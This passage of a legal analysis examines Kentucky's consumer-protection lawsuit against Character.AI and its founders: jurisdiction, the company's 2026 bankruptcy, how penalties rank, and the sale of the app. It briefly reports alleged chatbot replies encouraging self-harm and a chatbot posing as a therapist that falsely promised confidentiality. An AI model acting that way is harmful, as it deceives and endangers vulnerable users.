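Fairness is the easiest requirement for Kentucky to meet. The state has a strong interest in enforcing its own consumer law, and two wealthy executives can afford to defend a case in Frankfort. Gabhart found that defending a lawsuit in Kentucky did not unconstitutionally burden TikTok, but she relied on the scale of the company's operations, and that reasoning does not apply to individuals. Coleman could make the broader argument that people who profit from a national product should have to face the courts of the states where it causes harm. That argument is weaker against the founders than against the company, because Kentucky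 can sue the company without them.

Coleman's chances of keeping Shazeer in the case are best at the start. If a judge decides jurisdiction without hearing evidence, the state needs only a *prima facie* showing, meaning specific allegations that would establish jurisdiction if true. Shazeer's alleged control over safety and his decision to release the app might be enough for a judge who accepts that a national launch can be aimed at each state. De Freitas has a better chance of dismissal because Coleman says less about his decisions. If jurisdiction were still disputed after the two sides exchanged evidence, Coleman would need documents showing what each man decided about users in Kentucky or about a market that plainly included them.

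A dismissal for lack of jurisdiction would not clear the founders of wrongdoing, and Coleman could try to sue them in California. But courts have traditionally refused to enforce other states' penal laws, and the founders would probably argue that this rule covers Kentucky's civil penalties. A dismissal in Frankfort could therefore prevent Coleman from winning those penalties against them.

### How courts treated the founders' objection elsewhere

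Shazeer and De Freitas had already raised this objection in lawsuits by families. In March 2025 they asked a federal court in Texas to dismiss them from a case there, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025). Shazeer argued that the families had alleged no facts connecting him, Texas and their claims. He could make nearly the same argument in Kentucky.

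In May 2025, Judge Conway refused to dismiss the founders from Megan Garcia's lawsuit in Florida. Tech Justice Law, a group that represented Garcia, says Conway kept them in the case because of their personal involvement with the app. That account comes from the winning side and may make the ruling sound firmer than it was. Conway was deciding whether the case could continue, and at that stage she took Garcia's factual allegations as true.

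The ruling is still useful to Coleman because it concerns the same two men, the same app and much of the same conduct. A judge who found their work on the app enough to give a Florida court power over them might well find it enough for a Kentucky court. But Garcia sued over one child who used the app in Florida and died there. Coleman is suing on behalf of Kentuckians in general, and the two deaths he describes at length led to lawsuits in Florida and Colorado. Those deaths may show that the app was dangerous, but they do not connect the founders to Kentucky.

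The founders had no automatic right to appeal immediately. FIRE notes that a defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court generally has to wait to appeal. The January 2026 settlement left undecided whether the evidence would have supported jurisdiction over either founder, and whether a nationwide launch is enough for jurisdiction without a particular victim in the state.

### Why Coleman first filed a redacted complaint

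While jurisdiction remained undecided, the main public development in Kentucky concerned the complaint. On January 8, Coleman had asked the court to let him file the full text "conditionally under seal," which would keep it from the public until the judge decided what should stay confidential.

His grounds were the state's confidentiality rule for investigations, KRS 367.250, and his office's agreement with the company. The statute exempts disclosures required for law enforcement in the public interest.

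Kentucky's courts presume that the public may read court records, but a judge can seal them if the reasons for secrecy outweigh that presumption. Coleman cited *Roman Catholic Diocese of Lexington v. Noble* (2002), in which the Kentucky Supreme Court said that the strength of the presumption depends on a document's role in the judge's decision. That rule favors making a complaint public, since the complaint defines what the court has to decide. Coleman argued that breaking promises of confidentiality could make witnesses and companies less willing to cooperate with future investigations.

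Coleman took no position on whether the passages should stay hidden. He reserved the right to challenge the redactions and said he would ask the defendants to agree to a less redacted version. His proposed order left the company's confidentiality claims for the judge to decide later.

Coleman filed the unredacted version on Wednesday, October 7, nine months after the original, and his office shared it with Reuters. Horwitz does not say whether the company agreed to removing the redactions or Shepherd ordered it, so the timing is weak evidence of how the judge viewed the case.

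### What the unredacted complaint adds

The newly visible passages include a user's March 2025 report to Character.AI's help center about an aggressive chatbot, as well as the 2025 chats in which chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves.

Another part of the text contains the company's account records. The 40 attorneys general took their figure of 21.6 million US accounts from those records, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported. The figure probably comes from paragraph 33, which is among the arguments about jurisdiction and was completely blacked out in January. In paragraph 34 Coleman reasons that "those accounts necessarily include Kentucky residents," which suggests that the hidden figures were national. These figures help show that the company had a large business reaching Kentucky, but they add little about the founders unless other records show that either man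 followed its growth there.

The value of the example chats as evidence of willfulness depends on how they were produced, which is unclear, as Horwitz noted. If the company's safety staff produced them in tests, they would show that the company knew what its chatbots could write, but not that any child had read it. If users sent them in as complaints, the company would have had notice from the date of each complaint. If Coleman's investigators found them in stored chat logs, they could prove that users saw harmful replies, but not that anyone at the company had noticed.

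The message to the help center avoids much of this uncertainty because the user sent it directly to the company. It shows that the company had received a warning, though it does not prove that the chatbot wrote exactly what the user said. Coleman could compare the message's date with the safety assurances that Anand, the chief executive, gave later in 2025. Continuing to promise safety after such a warning would make the company look careless, especially if it never investigated.

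One message would prove little, since any service with millions of users receives complaints. Coleman would have a much stronger case for willfulness if he could show that many users reported similar replies and that people who could change the app received the reports and did little about them. He would also need to address the safeguards the company introduced in the same period, which it could cite as evidence that it took complaints seriously.

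The new examples do not help show what the founders knew, because they date from after both men had left. Internal messages or test results from before August 2024 would be more useful. If they showed that the founders knew of the danger while making decisions about the app's users across the country, they could support jurisdiction as well as willfulness.

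## October 2026: what the company's bankruptcy does to the penalties and the founders

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware's federal bankruptcy court on October 12, 2026, five days after Coleman filed the unredacted complaint. Judge Brendan Shannon took the case, number 26-11603. A company in Chapter 11 can reorganize or sell its assets, and Character Technologies chose a sale. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the app running, and that it would wind the app down if it could not find one.

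### Why the company ran out of money

The app cost far more to run than it earned. Colin Adams, by then the chief executive, gave the figures in a court declaration that the news site 404 Media reported and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, about half the monthly computing bill in 2025. The company said its losses had improved to $8 million to $9 million a month by August 2026.

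Legal costs added to the losses, but *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its business was unsustainable even without them. Coleman's publication of the full complaint did not trigger the bankruptcy either. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) mentions an agreement with Disney dated September 18, which suggests that preparations for a deal began at least 19 days before October 7.

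The lawsuits may have done more to scare off buyers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, only one of the 28 made an offer, which the company could not use, and the company's banker said that litigation and regulatory problems deterred bidders. But a banker who wants a court to approve a quick sale has a reason to blame outside events, and a company with such losses would have been hard to sell anyway.

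Adams also said the company had cut costs by switching from developing its own foundation models to adapting models that other developers had released openly. This matters to the founders because recent chats may not come from their model.

The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. That may be an estimate, because companies tick a range for their debts on the standard bankruptcy petition, and one range is $50 million to $100 million. When it filed, the company listed more than 200 creditors and other parties but had not submitted its detailed schedules of assets and debts. Kentucky's claim had no fixed amount, so the $50 million may include nothing for it.

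### Whether Kentucky's case can continue

A bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits and debt collection against the company without a judge's order. Under this automatic stay, set out in Section 362(a) of the Bankruptcy Code, creditors can't sue over events before the filing, enforce earlier judgments or seize the company's property. The stay prevents the fastest creditors from taking everything before the others get a share.

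Section 362(b)(4), the police-power exception, lets a government continue a lawsuit that enforces its "police and regulatory power," meaning its power to protect public health, safety and welfare. The government can also enforce the resulting judgment, unless it is a money judgment. Coleman can therefore probably ask Judge Shepherd in Frankfort to decide whether the company broke the law, issue an injunction and set a penalty, but he cannot then take the penalty from the company's bank account.

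Congress intended to let governments continue lawsuits like this one during a bankruptcy. A 1977 House committee report on the Bankruptcy Code listed consumer protection among the laws that governments could keep enforcing, including through lawsuits "attempting to fix damages for violation of such a law."

*SEC v. Brennan* (2000) shows the limit of the exception. The Securities and Exchange Commission had won a judgment of about $75 million against Robert Brennan, a brokerage founder who then went bankrupt. The SEC persuaded a judge to order him to bring an offshore trust's assets back to the United States. A federal appeals court in New York held that this order violated the stay, because by then the SEC was only trying to collect.

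An injunction can cost a company money without being a money judgment. In *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let Pennsylvania enforce an order requiring a bankrupt coal company to repair the land it had mined, even though the repairs would use money that creditors wanted. Kentucky could cite that decision if the company objected to the cost of better age checks.

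The company could argue that parts of Kentucky's case fall outside the exception. Courts refuse to apply it when a government is mainly protecting its own finances or settling private rights. In *Chao v. Hospital Staffing Services* (2001), the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky held that the exception did not cover a Labor Department suit over a bankrupt company's unpaid workers, because the suit mainly served those workers' private claims. Coleman's requests to return subscription fees and his unjust enrichment count look most like the claims in *Chao*. The injunction and the civil penalty are more likely to fall within the exception, since both enforce a law that protects the public. A judge could let those two proceed and halt the rest.

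The bankruptcy probably does not give the company a new way to move the case to federal court. 28 U.S.C. 1452 normally allows a party to move a bankruptcy-related lawsuit there, but it excludes a government's suit to enforce its police or regulatory power.

There appears to be no public report of anyone asking either judge to rule on the stay. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) lists some of the Delaware filings through November 20, and these concern the sale and the appointment of a privacy ombudsman. Kentucky signed the October 14 notice from 40 attorneys general. Bot Mutiny reported that the states reserved the right to bring enforcement actions in that notice. Shepherd could decide for himself that the exception applies, but if he were wrong, another court could undo what he did next. Coleman would be safer asking Shannon first.

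### Where a penalty ranks among the debts

To get money from the company, Kentucky has to file a claim in the bankruptcy like any other creditor. Governments have at least 180 days from the start of the case to file, which gives Kentucky until at least about April 10, 2027. If Shepherd has not set a penalty when the money is ready to distribute, Shannon can estimate the claim so that the other creditors don't have to wait.

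Even a large claim may be worth nothing because of its rank. Creditors with collateral are paid first from its proceeds. The costs of the bankruptcy and certain priority debts, such as some unpaid wages and taxes, come next. Ordinary unsecured creditors, such as suppliers and people with injury claims, share what remains. Section 726(a)(4) ranks fines and penalties below all of these unless they compensate the claimant for an actual financial loss. A civil penalty under Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act does not compensate anyone, so it would rank below them.

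The ranking sensibly protects the company's other creditors. A penalty is meant to punish the wrongdoer, but when a company cannot pay its debts, every dollar it pays in penalties reduces what its other creditors receive. Some of those creditors could be families whose children the app allegedly harmed.

Section 726 applies directly only in Chapter 7, where a trustee sells everything and the company closes. In *United States v. Reorganized CF&I Fabricators of Utah* (1996), a Chapter 11 case, the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy court could not rank the federal tax agency's penalty claim below ordinary debts just because it was a penalty. Kentucky could cite that decision to ask that its penalties rank equally with ordinary debts.

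A plan that gave Kentucky an equal share would still have to satisfy section 1129(a)(7), which indirectly brings in the Chapter 7 ranking. A creditor who votes against a Chapter 11 plan must receive at least as much as a Chapter 7 liquidation would have paid. Any supplier who voted no could therefore object that it would have been paid before Kentucky in Chapter 7. Kentucky could not make that objection to a plan that gave it nothing, because it would probably get nothing in Chapter 7 either. It would have to argue instead that the plan unfairly discriminated against it.

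Other money Coleman asked for might rank higher. Restitution repays what subscribers lost, so it would probably count as an ordinary debt. Disgorgement is less certain, because the US Supreme Court treated it as a penalty when applying a filing deadline in *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017). A bankruptcy judge might do the same here if the money went to the state rather than to users.

The company kept the app open after October 12, so it could also commit new violations during the bankruptcy. Debts from running a business during bankruptcy are usually paid before most others. But the appeals court that covers Delaware refused to give a criminal fine that priority in *Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Resources v. Tri-State Clinical Laboratories* (1999), and the company's other creditors would want a civil penalty treated the same way.

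### An example with a $57 million penalty

Suppose the sale brings in $50 million, and the company owes $8 million in bankruptcy costs and priority debts, $12 million in secured debts and $60 million in ordinary debts. These are round numbers for illustration, not figures from the company's accounts. Suppose also that Kentucky wins $57 million, the maximum if each of the state's estimated 28,000 accounts with a declared age under 18 counts as one violation.

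After the first two groups take their $20 million, $30 million is left.

| | Penalty ranks behind ordinary debts | Penalty ranks equally with them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary creditors, owed $60 million | $30 million (50 cents on the dollar) | $15.4 million (about 26 cents) |
| Kentucky, owed $57 million | Nothing | $14.6 million (about 26 cents) |

In the first column, the sale would have to bring in more than $80 million before Kentucky received anything, and $137 million before it received the full penalty. In the second column, everything Kentucky gains comes out of the ordinary creditors' share. If a court counted every Kentucky account and set the penalty at $583 million, an equal ranking would give Kentucky $27.2 million and leave the ordinary creditors with less than 5 cents on the dollar. They would have good reason to contest both the ranking and the method of counting.

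### Whether the penalty survives the bankruptcy

A discharge is a court order that frees a debtor from old debts. Under section 1141(d)(3), a company does not get one from a Chapter 11 plan if it liquidates substantially all its property and stops doing business. Congress wanted to prevent empty corporations from being revived free of their debts. If Character Technologies sells everything and closes, it will still owe Kentucky's penalty but will have nothing left to pay it with.

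If the company stayed in business under a reorganization plan, it could normally discharge the penalty. Section 1141(d)(6) makes an exception for some debts owed to a government because of fraud. Coleman would have trouble using it because the company collected its fees from users, not the state.

Bankruptcy protects individuals less than companies. Under section 523(a)(7), an individual in bankruptcy generally cannot discharge a penalty payable to a government. If Kentucky won a penalty against Shazeer or De Freitas, he could not easily escape it by filing for bankruptcy himself.

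### Whether the stay protects the founders

Neither founder appears to have filed for bankruptcy, and the automatic stay normally protects only the debtor. Coleman can continue suing both men even if the case against the company stops.

Courts sometimes extend the protection to people closely tied to the company. The best-known example is *A.H. Robins v. Piccinin* (1986), which involved the maker of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. A federal appeals court upheld a halt to lawsuits against other defendants, including company officers. It reasoned that a judgment against a defendant whom the company had to reimburse in full was in effect a judgment against the company.

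Shazeer and De Freitas could make the same argument if Character Technologies had promised to cover their losses. But they left in August 2024, so defending a lawsuit would not distract them from running or selling the company. The police-power exception would presumably also apply to an extended stay, as it does to the original.

A separate injunction would be a greater threat to Coleman. Section 105 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a judge issue orders needed to carry out the code, and the exceptions to the automatic stay do not limit this power as they limit the stay. In 2019, the judge in the bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin, used this power to pause states' lawsuits against the company and its owners, the Sackler family.

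Such a pause has become harder to get. In *In re Parlement Technologies* (2024), the former owner of the social network Parler tried to pause a lawsuit by its former chief executive against other people connected with the company. Judge Craig Goldblatt, of the same Delaware court as Shannon, refused. He held that a company could no longer justify a pause on the ground that its bankruptcy plan might eventually release those people from liability. A company can still get one if it needs its managers' full attention or a short time to negotiate, but those reasons are weak here because the two founders left before the bankruptcy.

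### Why a plan cannot force Kentucky to release the founders

Goldblatt was applying *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024). The Sacklers had offered up to $6 billion toward Purdue's bankruptcy plan. In return, the plan would have ended opioid lawsuits against them, including those of people who had not agreed to it. The US Supreme Court rejected the plan 5–4. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the Bankruptcy Code does not let a plan release people who are not bankrupt from claims against them unless the claimants consent. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the ruling would cost opioid victims the money they had been promised.

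After *Purdue*, Shazeer and De Freitas cannot force Kentucky to drop its claims against them by paying into Character Technologies' bankruptcy plan. They would need Coleman's agreement.

The Supreme Court did not define consent, and lower courts disagree about it. In *In re Smallhold* (2024), Goldblatt held that a plan could bind creditors who voted without ticking a box to opt out of the release, but not creditors who never voted. Other judges may rule differently, so Coleman's office would have to read any ballot carefully and object in writing, or it could lose its claims against two wealthy defendants.

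*Purdue* does not protect claims that belong to the company. If the founders damaged Character Technologies, its right to sue them is a company asset, which it can settle, sell or give up with the court's approval. Courts often treat veil-piercing claims as the company's too when they would help every creditor equally. Coleman could therefore lose his "alter ego" theory in a settlement he opposed. That theory was already his weakest argument for holding the founders liable, and he would still have his claim that they personally broke the Consumer Protection Act.

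The Google deal is probably still open to challenge in the bankruptcy. A bankrupt company can recover some payments it made for too little in return. The Bankruptcy Code covers payments from the two years before the filing, and the founders left for Google about two years and two months before it, but state laws usually allow four years. A challenge would also have to show that the company gave up something of its own. Any money recovered would go to all the creditors, with Kentucky's penalty last in line.

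### Indemnification and insurance

Executives usually have two kinds of protection against lawsuits over their work. The first is indemnification, a company's promise to pay an executive's legal costs and sometimes any judgment. Delaware's corporation law allows a company to cover judgments and fines if the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving the company's interests. It also requires a company to pay the defense costs of directors and certain senior officers who win their case. The promise can continue after the executive leaves. Character Technologies' agreements with its founders are not public, but companies with major investors usually have them.

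Coleman's legal theory could help the founders. He can prove a willful violation by showing "inexcusable carelessness," and a careless executive may still have acted in good faith. The company could therefore owe a founder reimbursement for a penalty even if a court found his conduct willful.

Bankruptcy makes the promise much less valuable. The founders did the work at issue before the filing, so a claim for reimbursement would normally rank as an ordinary debt. In the example above, a founder who spent $4 million on lawyers would get back $2 million at most. He could get back nothing for a penalty, because Section 502(e)(1)(B) disallows a reimbursement claim by someone who shares the company's liability while it is still uncertain whether he will have to pay. Shazeer or De Freitas might also have obtained a promise from Google as part of the 2024 deal, but the companies have not disclosed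 the deal's full terms.

Directors' and officers' insurance is the second protection, and it matters most when the company cannot pay. A typical policy has three parts, which insurers call sides:

- Side A pays executives directly when the company cannot or may not indemnify them.
- Side B reimburses the company for indemnifying them.
- Side C covers the company when it is a defendant itself.

The three sides often share one limit, and legal fees reduce it. The families' lawsuits may already have used up part of the company's coverage. The policies usually cover claims made during the policy period, so the relevant policy is the one in force when Coleman sued in January 2026, not the one from when the founders ran the company.

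The company's creditors might want the insurance money too. Bankruptcy courts generally treat the policy as the company's property, but they don't always treat the money it pays out that way. In *In re Allied Digital Technologies* (2004), a Delaware bankruptcy judge allowed an insurer to pay former executives' defense costs over the objection of the company's trustee. Many policies also require the insurer to pay individuals before the company.

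In Kentucky's lawsuit, insurance is more likely to pay for the founders' defense than for a penalty. Many policies exclude fines and penalties, and some states prohibit insuring them. Most policies also exclude illegal profits once a final judgment establishes them. A settlement could be easier to insure, particularly if the founders paid it as restitution, which would give both sides a reason not to call it a penalty.

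### What the claims against the founders are worth now

The founders, who were a second source of money before October 12, are now probably the only realistic source of payment for a large civil penalty, because Kentucky can win a penalty against the company and still collect nothing.

The Federal Trade Commission faced a similar situation with Celsius, a bankrupt cryptocurrency lender. In July 2023 the company agreed to a $4.7 billion judgment, which the FTC suspended so that the remaining assets could go to customers. Celsius's three founders did not join the settlement, and the FTC continued its case against them. Coleman could make a similar deal with Character Technologies for an injunction and a penalty figure. The company has little reason left to dispute the amount. The deal would not establish what Shazeer or De Freitas did, so Coleman would have to prove the case against them separately.

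The bankruptcy also weakens a defense the founders might have hoped to share with the company, that a huge penalty is excessive. In a court that considers ability to pay, a bankrupt company can make that argument, but Shazeer would find it much harder because of his reported gains from the Google deal.

But the company's bankruptcy does not make the claims against the founders easier to prove, and a court cannot hold them liable for the company's whole penalty just because the company didn't pay it. If a court counted only public assurances as violations, the state would spend more arguing over jurisdiction than it could win from either man. Suing them makes financial sense only if a court counts violations per user or orders disgorgement of some of the Google money.

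The evidence may also become harder to get. Coleman needs internal messages and test results from the founders' time, and Character Technologies holds most of them. The police-power exception should let him keep demanding documents, but a company that is selling its assets has fewer people to search for them. According to Adams, many employees had already quit because they doubted the company would last. Coleman would be wise to ask Shannon for an order preserving the company's records before any sale closes.

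## November and December 2026: the sale of Character.AI and the order's reach over a buyer

Disney made the first offer for part of Character Technologies. On October 13, the day after the bankruptcy filing, it agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual license to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims the company owned. Because the license is non-exclusive, another buyer could still take over the app. According to Faisal, Disney would get code for model training and safety, but no user data or finished models.

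Disney's offer set the minimum price for an auction. Bankruptcy lawyers call such an opening bidder a stalking horse, and the seller usually promises it a fee if someone outbids it. Disney's fee was $700,000, and a rival would have had to offer at least $21.7 million.

Disney planned to spend far more on Character.AI's employees than on its technology. Rijo (2026) reported in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* that it budgeted $180 million for staff. That money would not go to the company's creditors. In a similarly structured deal in 2024, Google licensed the technology and hired people who had built it.

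### The states' objections to the auction rules

Kentucky, 38 other states and the District of Columbia filed the October 14 notice. The states had been negotiating safety and privacy terms with the company but "could not reach agreement" before it went bankrupt, according to Bot Mutiny. In the notice, they listed conditions for any buyer and reserved the right to object later.

On October 23, 31 states and the District of Columbia objected to the company's proposed rules for the auction. Florida and eight other states followed. The US Trustee, the Justice Department's watchdog over bankruptcy cases, also objected. At a hearing on October 30, Judge Shannon indicated that he would overrule all the objections, according to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026). He approved the rules on November 4.

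The final rules dropped a proposed paragraph under which creditors who stayed silent would have counted as agreeing to the sale. That paragraph could have hurt the states, because consent is one of the grounds on which a judge can free a bankrupt company's property from a creditor's claim. Shannon's decision covered only how the auction would run, so the states could still oppose the sale itself.

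### The bidder for the app

On November 14 the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of the company's debts, and it would get $350,000 if another bidder won. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. News reports after the auction identified the backer as Octave Fund I, a venture fund.

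Forty-two attorneys general, including Coleman, objected to this deal on November 23. The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honor requests to delete data, and could resell the chats, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The attorneys general complained that the company had told bidders about safety failures and legal risks that it had not disclosed to the court or the states. They also found it suspicious that the buyer had to hire only one employee, the company's top lawyer, when the company had told the court that the buyer had no ties to Character.AI.

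Duncan (2026) noted in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* that the states objected separately to Disney's license. Jones argues that Shannon should pause the sale of the data and the models until he knows how the company built them, because the company may have had no right to some of the data it used.

### The auction result

Smirks and Pangs won the December 1 auction after raising its cash offer to $24.7 million. Its full bid, which the company valued at over $32 million, also included a non-cash portion, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Immersive Holdings, the backup bidder, offered $22.5 million in cash and would get the app if the winning deal fell through. Disney won its license and claims at its original price of $20 million.

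The two winning bids would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's reported debts of more than $50 million. Kentucky's penalty would probably rank behind most of those debts, so it has little chance of being paid from the sale.

Shannon had planned to consider both deals on December 3 and 4, but the hearing moved to December 7 and 8. He had not approved either deal by December 6, when Faisal published his report. The company expects to complete the sales around December 31.

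The hearing is the states' best chance to change the sale's terms. If Shannon approves the sale and finds that the buyer acted in good faith, section 363(m) of the Bankruptcy Code generally protects it from reversal on appeal, unless a court puts the sale on hold first.

### The states' conditions and the contract

On November 5 the company filed a standard contract for buyers of anything outside Disney's license. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, the contract omitted all nine conditions the states had set in October. Under its terms, an investigation by an attorney general would not count as a "material adverse effect," a serious problem that can let a buyer back out.

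Smirks and Pangs signed a longer contract on November 16. In it, Character Technologies made statements about user consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with attorneys general. These statements lapse when the sale closes, and the buyer makes no privacy or safety commitments for the period afterward (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

The table compares the states' main conditions with that contract and with the injunction Kentucky requested in January, which would ban deceptive and unfair practices in general terms.

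| States' condition | Buyer's duty in the November 16 contract | Kentucky's requested injunction |
|---|---|---|
| Check age by more than a stated birthdate | None | No specific requirement, though a judge could add one |
| Limit minors' open-ended chats | None | Only if the judge finds such chats unfair |
| Remove characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers | None | Would ban deceptive claims to be a professional, but might allow a clearly fictional doctor |
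| Provide safeguards for users in crisis | None | Only if the judge finds their absence unfair |
| Stop training models on chats without valid consent | None | Could apply, because Coleman calls the use of children's chats unfair |
| Let all users delete their data before a sale | None | No request |
| Stop misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human | None | Would apply directly |

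The states also want a privacy program and a way for users to opt out of targeted advertising on all their devices. The advertising condition matters somewhat in practice because the opening bid covered the company's accounts with advertising networks, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*.

The states' conditions are more specific than Kentucky's requested injunction and would be easier to enforce. If Shannon included them in the sale order, Kentucky could get much of what an injunction would give it without first proving that Character Technologies broke the law. But the conditions would not punish past conduct, and Kentucky might have to go to Delaware to enforce them.

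### The company's and buyer's response

Character Technologies denies that it is selling chats to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, it says user information will move with the app so that people can keep their accounts, characters and conversations. It also says the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data. Smirks and Pangs says it will maintain the company's "high safety and privacy standards."

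When Character.AI announced in 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors, it called its approach "more conservative than our peers" in many respects, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The states reply that those limits are voluntary, apply only to users the company correctly identifies as minors, and do not cover the Stories feature.

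Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale is a concession to the states, which had asked for it nine days before the company announced it. But the company relied on stated birthdates for years, and the states believe it classified many children's chats as adults' data. If it has not corrected those records, some children's chats would still go to the buyer. The exclusion also does not protect adults who discussed suicide or illness with a chatbot. And the buyer would get the AI models, which Coleman says the company improved with children's conversations.

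The parties also disagree about what the company promised users. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy prohibits the transfer of personal data, section 363(b)(1) lets it sell the data only in line with that policy, or after a privacy ombudsman has examined the sale and the judge has approved it. The states quote the policy's statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Bot Mutiny argues that the policy made no promise against transferring data. The company has the better argument if "sell" means selling data on its own, not as part of a whole business. Kentucky's own Consumer Data Protection Act excludes bankruptcy transfers from its definition of a data sale.

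Some users may have relied on what a chatbot told them rather than on the policy. Jones cites a test by two consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Although the company's lawyers didn't write that promise, a user in distress would be more likely to believe it than to read the policy. The promise also supports Coleman's claim that the chatbots deceived people.

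Shannon handled a similar dispute in 2015, when he oversaw the bankruptcy of RadioShack, an electronics chain that wanted to sell information about millions of customers. State attorneys general objected, and the parties negotiated a settlement that sharply reduced the amount of data for sale and let customers opt out. A similar compromise seems possible here, especially since Character.AI has already agreed to leave out minors' accounts. But RadioShack was mostly selling contact details and shopping records, which are easier to trim than conversations, where any sentence may reveal a person's identity.

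### Whether the buyer owes penalties for past conduct

Character Technologies wants to sell its assets "free and clear," meaning without the claims that other people have against them. Creditors then look to the sale price for payment and cannot pursue the buyer. Section 363(f) allows this if at least one of five conditions holds:

- Other law allows a sale free of the creditor's interest in the property.
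- The creditor consents.
- The interest is a lien (a right to be paid from the property), and the price exceeds the value of all the liens.
- There is a genuine dispute over the interest.
- A court could make the creditor accept money in place of the interest.

A state's demand for a penalty is less obviously an interest in property than a lien is, but the federal appeals court that covers Delaware read the term broadly in *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003). American Airlines had bought TWA's assets in bankruptcy, and people with discrimination claims against TWA wanted American to honor those claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took their side. The court ruled that the sale had cut off the claims because they arose from the business American had bought. It added that making American pay would have put those claimants ahead of creditors who could collect only from the sale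 price.

That reasoning applies closely to Kentucky. Its claim for penalties arises from operating the app, the company disputes the claim, and a penalty is paid in money. If Kentucky could collect from Smirks and Pangs, it could receive full payment while creditors who rank above it received only part of what they were owed. Shannon can therefore probably approve the sale free of Kentucky's penalties over Kentucky's objection.

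Smirks and Pangs' November contract requires a court order finding that it has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes.

Kentucky would have a hard time collecting from the buyer even without such an order. Under ordinary state law, someone who buys a company's assets does not take on its debts. The Kentucky Supreme Court recognized four exceptions, known as successor liability, in *Pearson v. National Feeding Systems* (2002). The buyer is liable if it agrees to take on the debt, if the deal is really a merger, if the buyer is merely the old company under another name, or if the parties arranged the sale to cheat creditors.

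Of the four, Coleman could argue continuation most easily, because the same app would keep operating under the same brand. But courts usually look for the same owners on both sides, and there is no report that Octave owned part of Character Technologies. A requirement to hire the company's top lawyer does not make the buyer the same business. The buyer offered to take on some debts, but it would have no reason to include a state's unproven penalty claim.

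Poor notice can also defeat a free-and-clear order. In *Elliott v. General Motors* (2016), a federal appeals court in New York refused to let the new GM use the company's 2009 bankruptcy sale order to block claims by owners of cars with faulty ignition switches, because the old company had not told them about the defect before the sale. Kentucky cannot make that argument, because it knew about its claims and took part in the bankruptcy before the auction.

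### Whether an order against "successors" would bind the buyer

The injunction Coleman requested would bind the company's successors, among others. But there is no report that he had obtained any injunction before the auction, so that provision does not yet bind Smirks and Pangs.

Naming "successors" in a later order might have only a limited effect. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), the US Supreme Court said that the term does not automatically bind everyone who later acquires a business. A court has to examine the buyer's relationship with the defendant, such as whether the buyer took over the business to help the defendant escape the order.

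Coleman could get more help from *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973). The Supreme Court held that the buyer of a soft-drink business had to help fix an illegal firing by the previous owner, because the buyer knew about the violation at the time of the sale. Smirks and Pangs certainly knows about Kentucky's lawsuit. But in the bottling case the labor board had found a violation and issued its order before the sale, while Kentucky has only made allegations. Both decisions also concern federal labor law, so a Kentucky judge would not have to follow them here.

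If Judge Shepherd issued an injunction after the sale closed, it would bind a company that no longer ran the app. Coleman could ask him to add Smirks and Pangs as a defendant, because Kentucky's civil rules allow a court to add anyone who acquires a party's interest during a case. Smirks and Pangs would probably reply that the Delaware sale order protected it from being added to the case. Its contract also requires a sale order that imposes no duties on it beyond those it has accepted.

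Coleman could seek a temporary order against Character Technologies before the sale closes, which KRS 367.190 makes easier than in most lawsuits. The buyer would then take over the app knowing an order was in force. He could cite *In re Torwico Electronics* (1993), in which the appeals court that covers Delaware held that bankruptcy could not erase a state's order to clean up hazardous waste. The court did not treat the order as a debt because the pollution was continuing. Coleman would have to persuade a judge that the app's alleged dangers are also continuing, and the company would point to its removal of open-ended chat for minors. Even if he succeeded, the buyer could argue that section 363(f) cuts off more than the court considered in *Torwico*, which did not involve a sale.

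It would be safer for Coleman to ask Shannon to add a sentence to the sale order stating that it does not limit Kentucky's power to regulate the buyer as the new owner. Governments often request such a sentence, and it would let Coleman demand safety measures from the buyer without arguing that the buyer had inherited the company's wrongdoing.

### Whether Kentucky can sue the buyer for its own conduct

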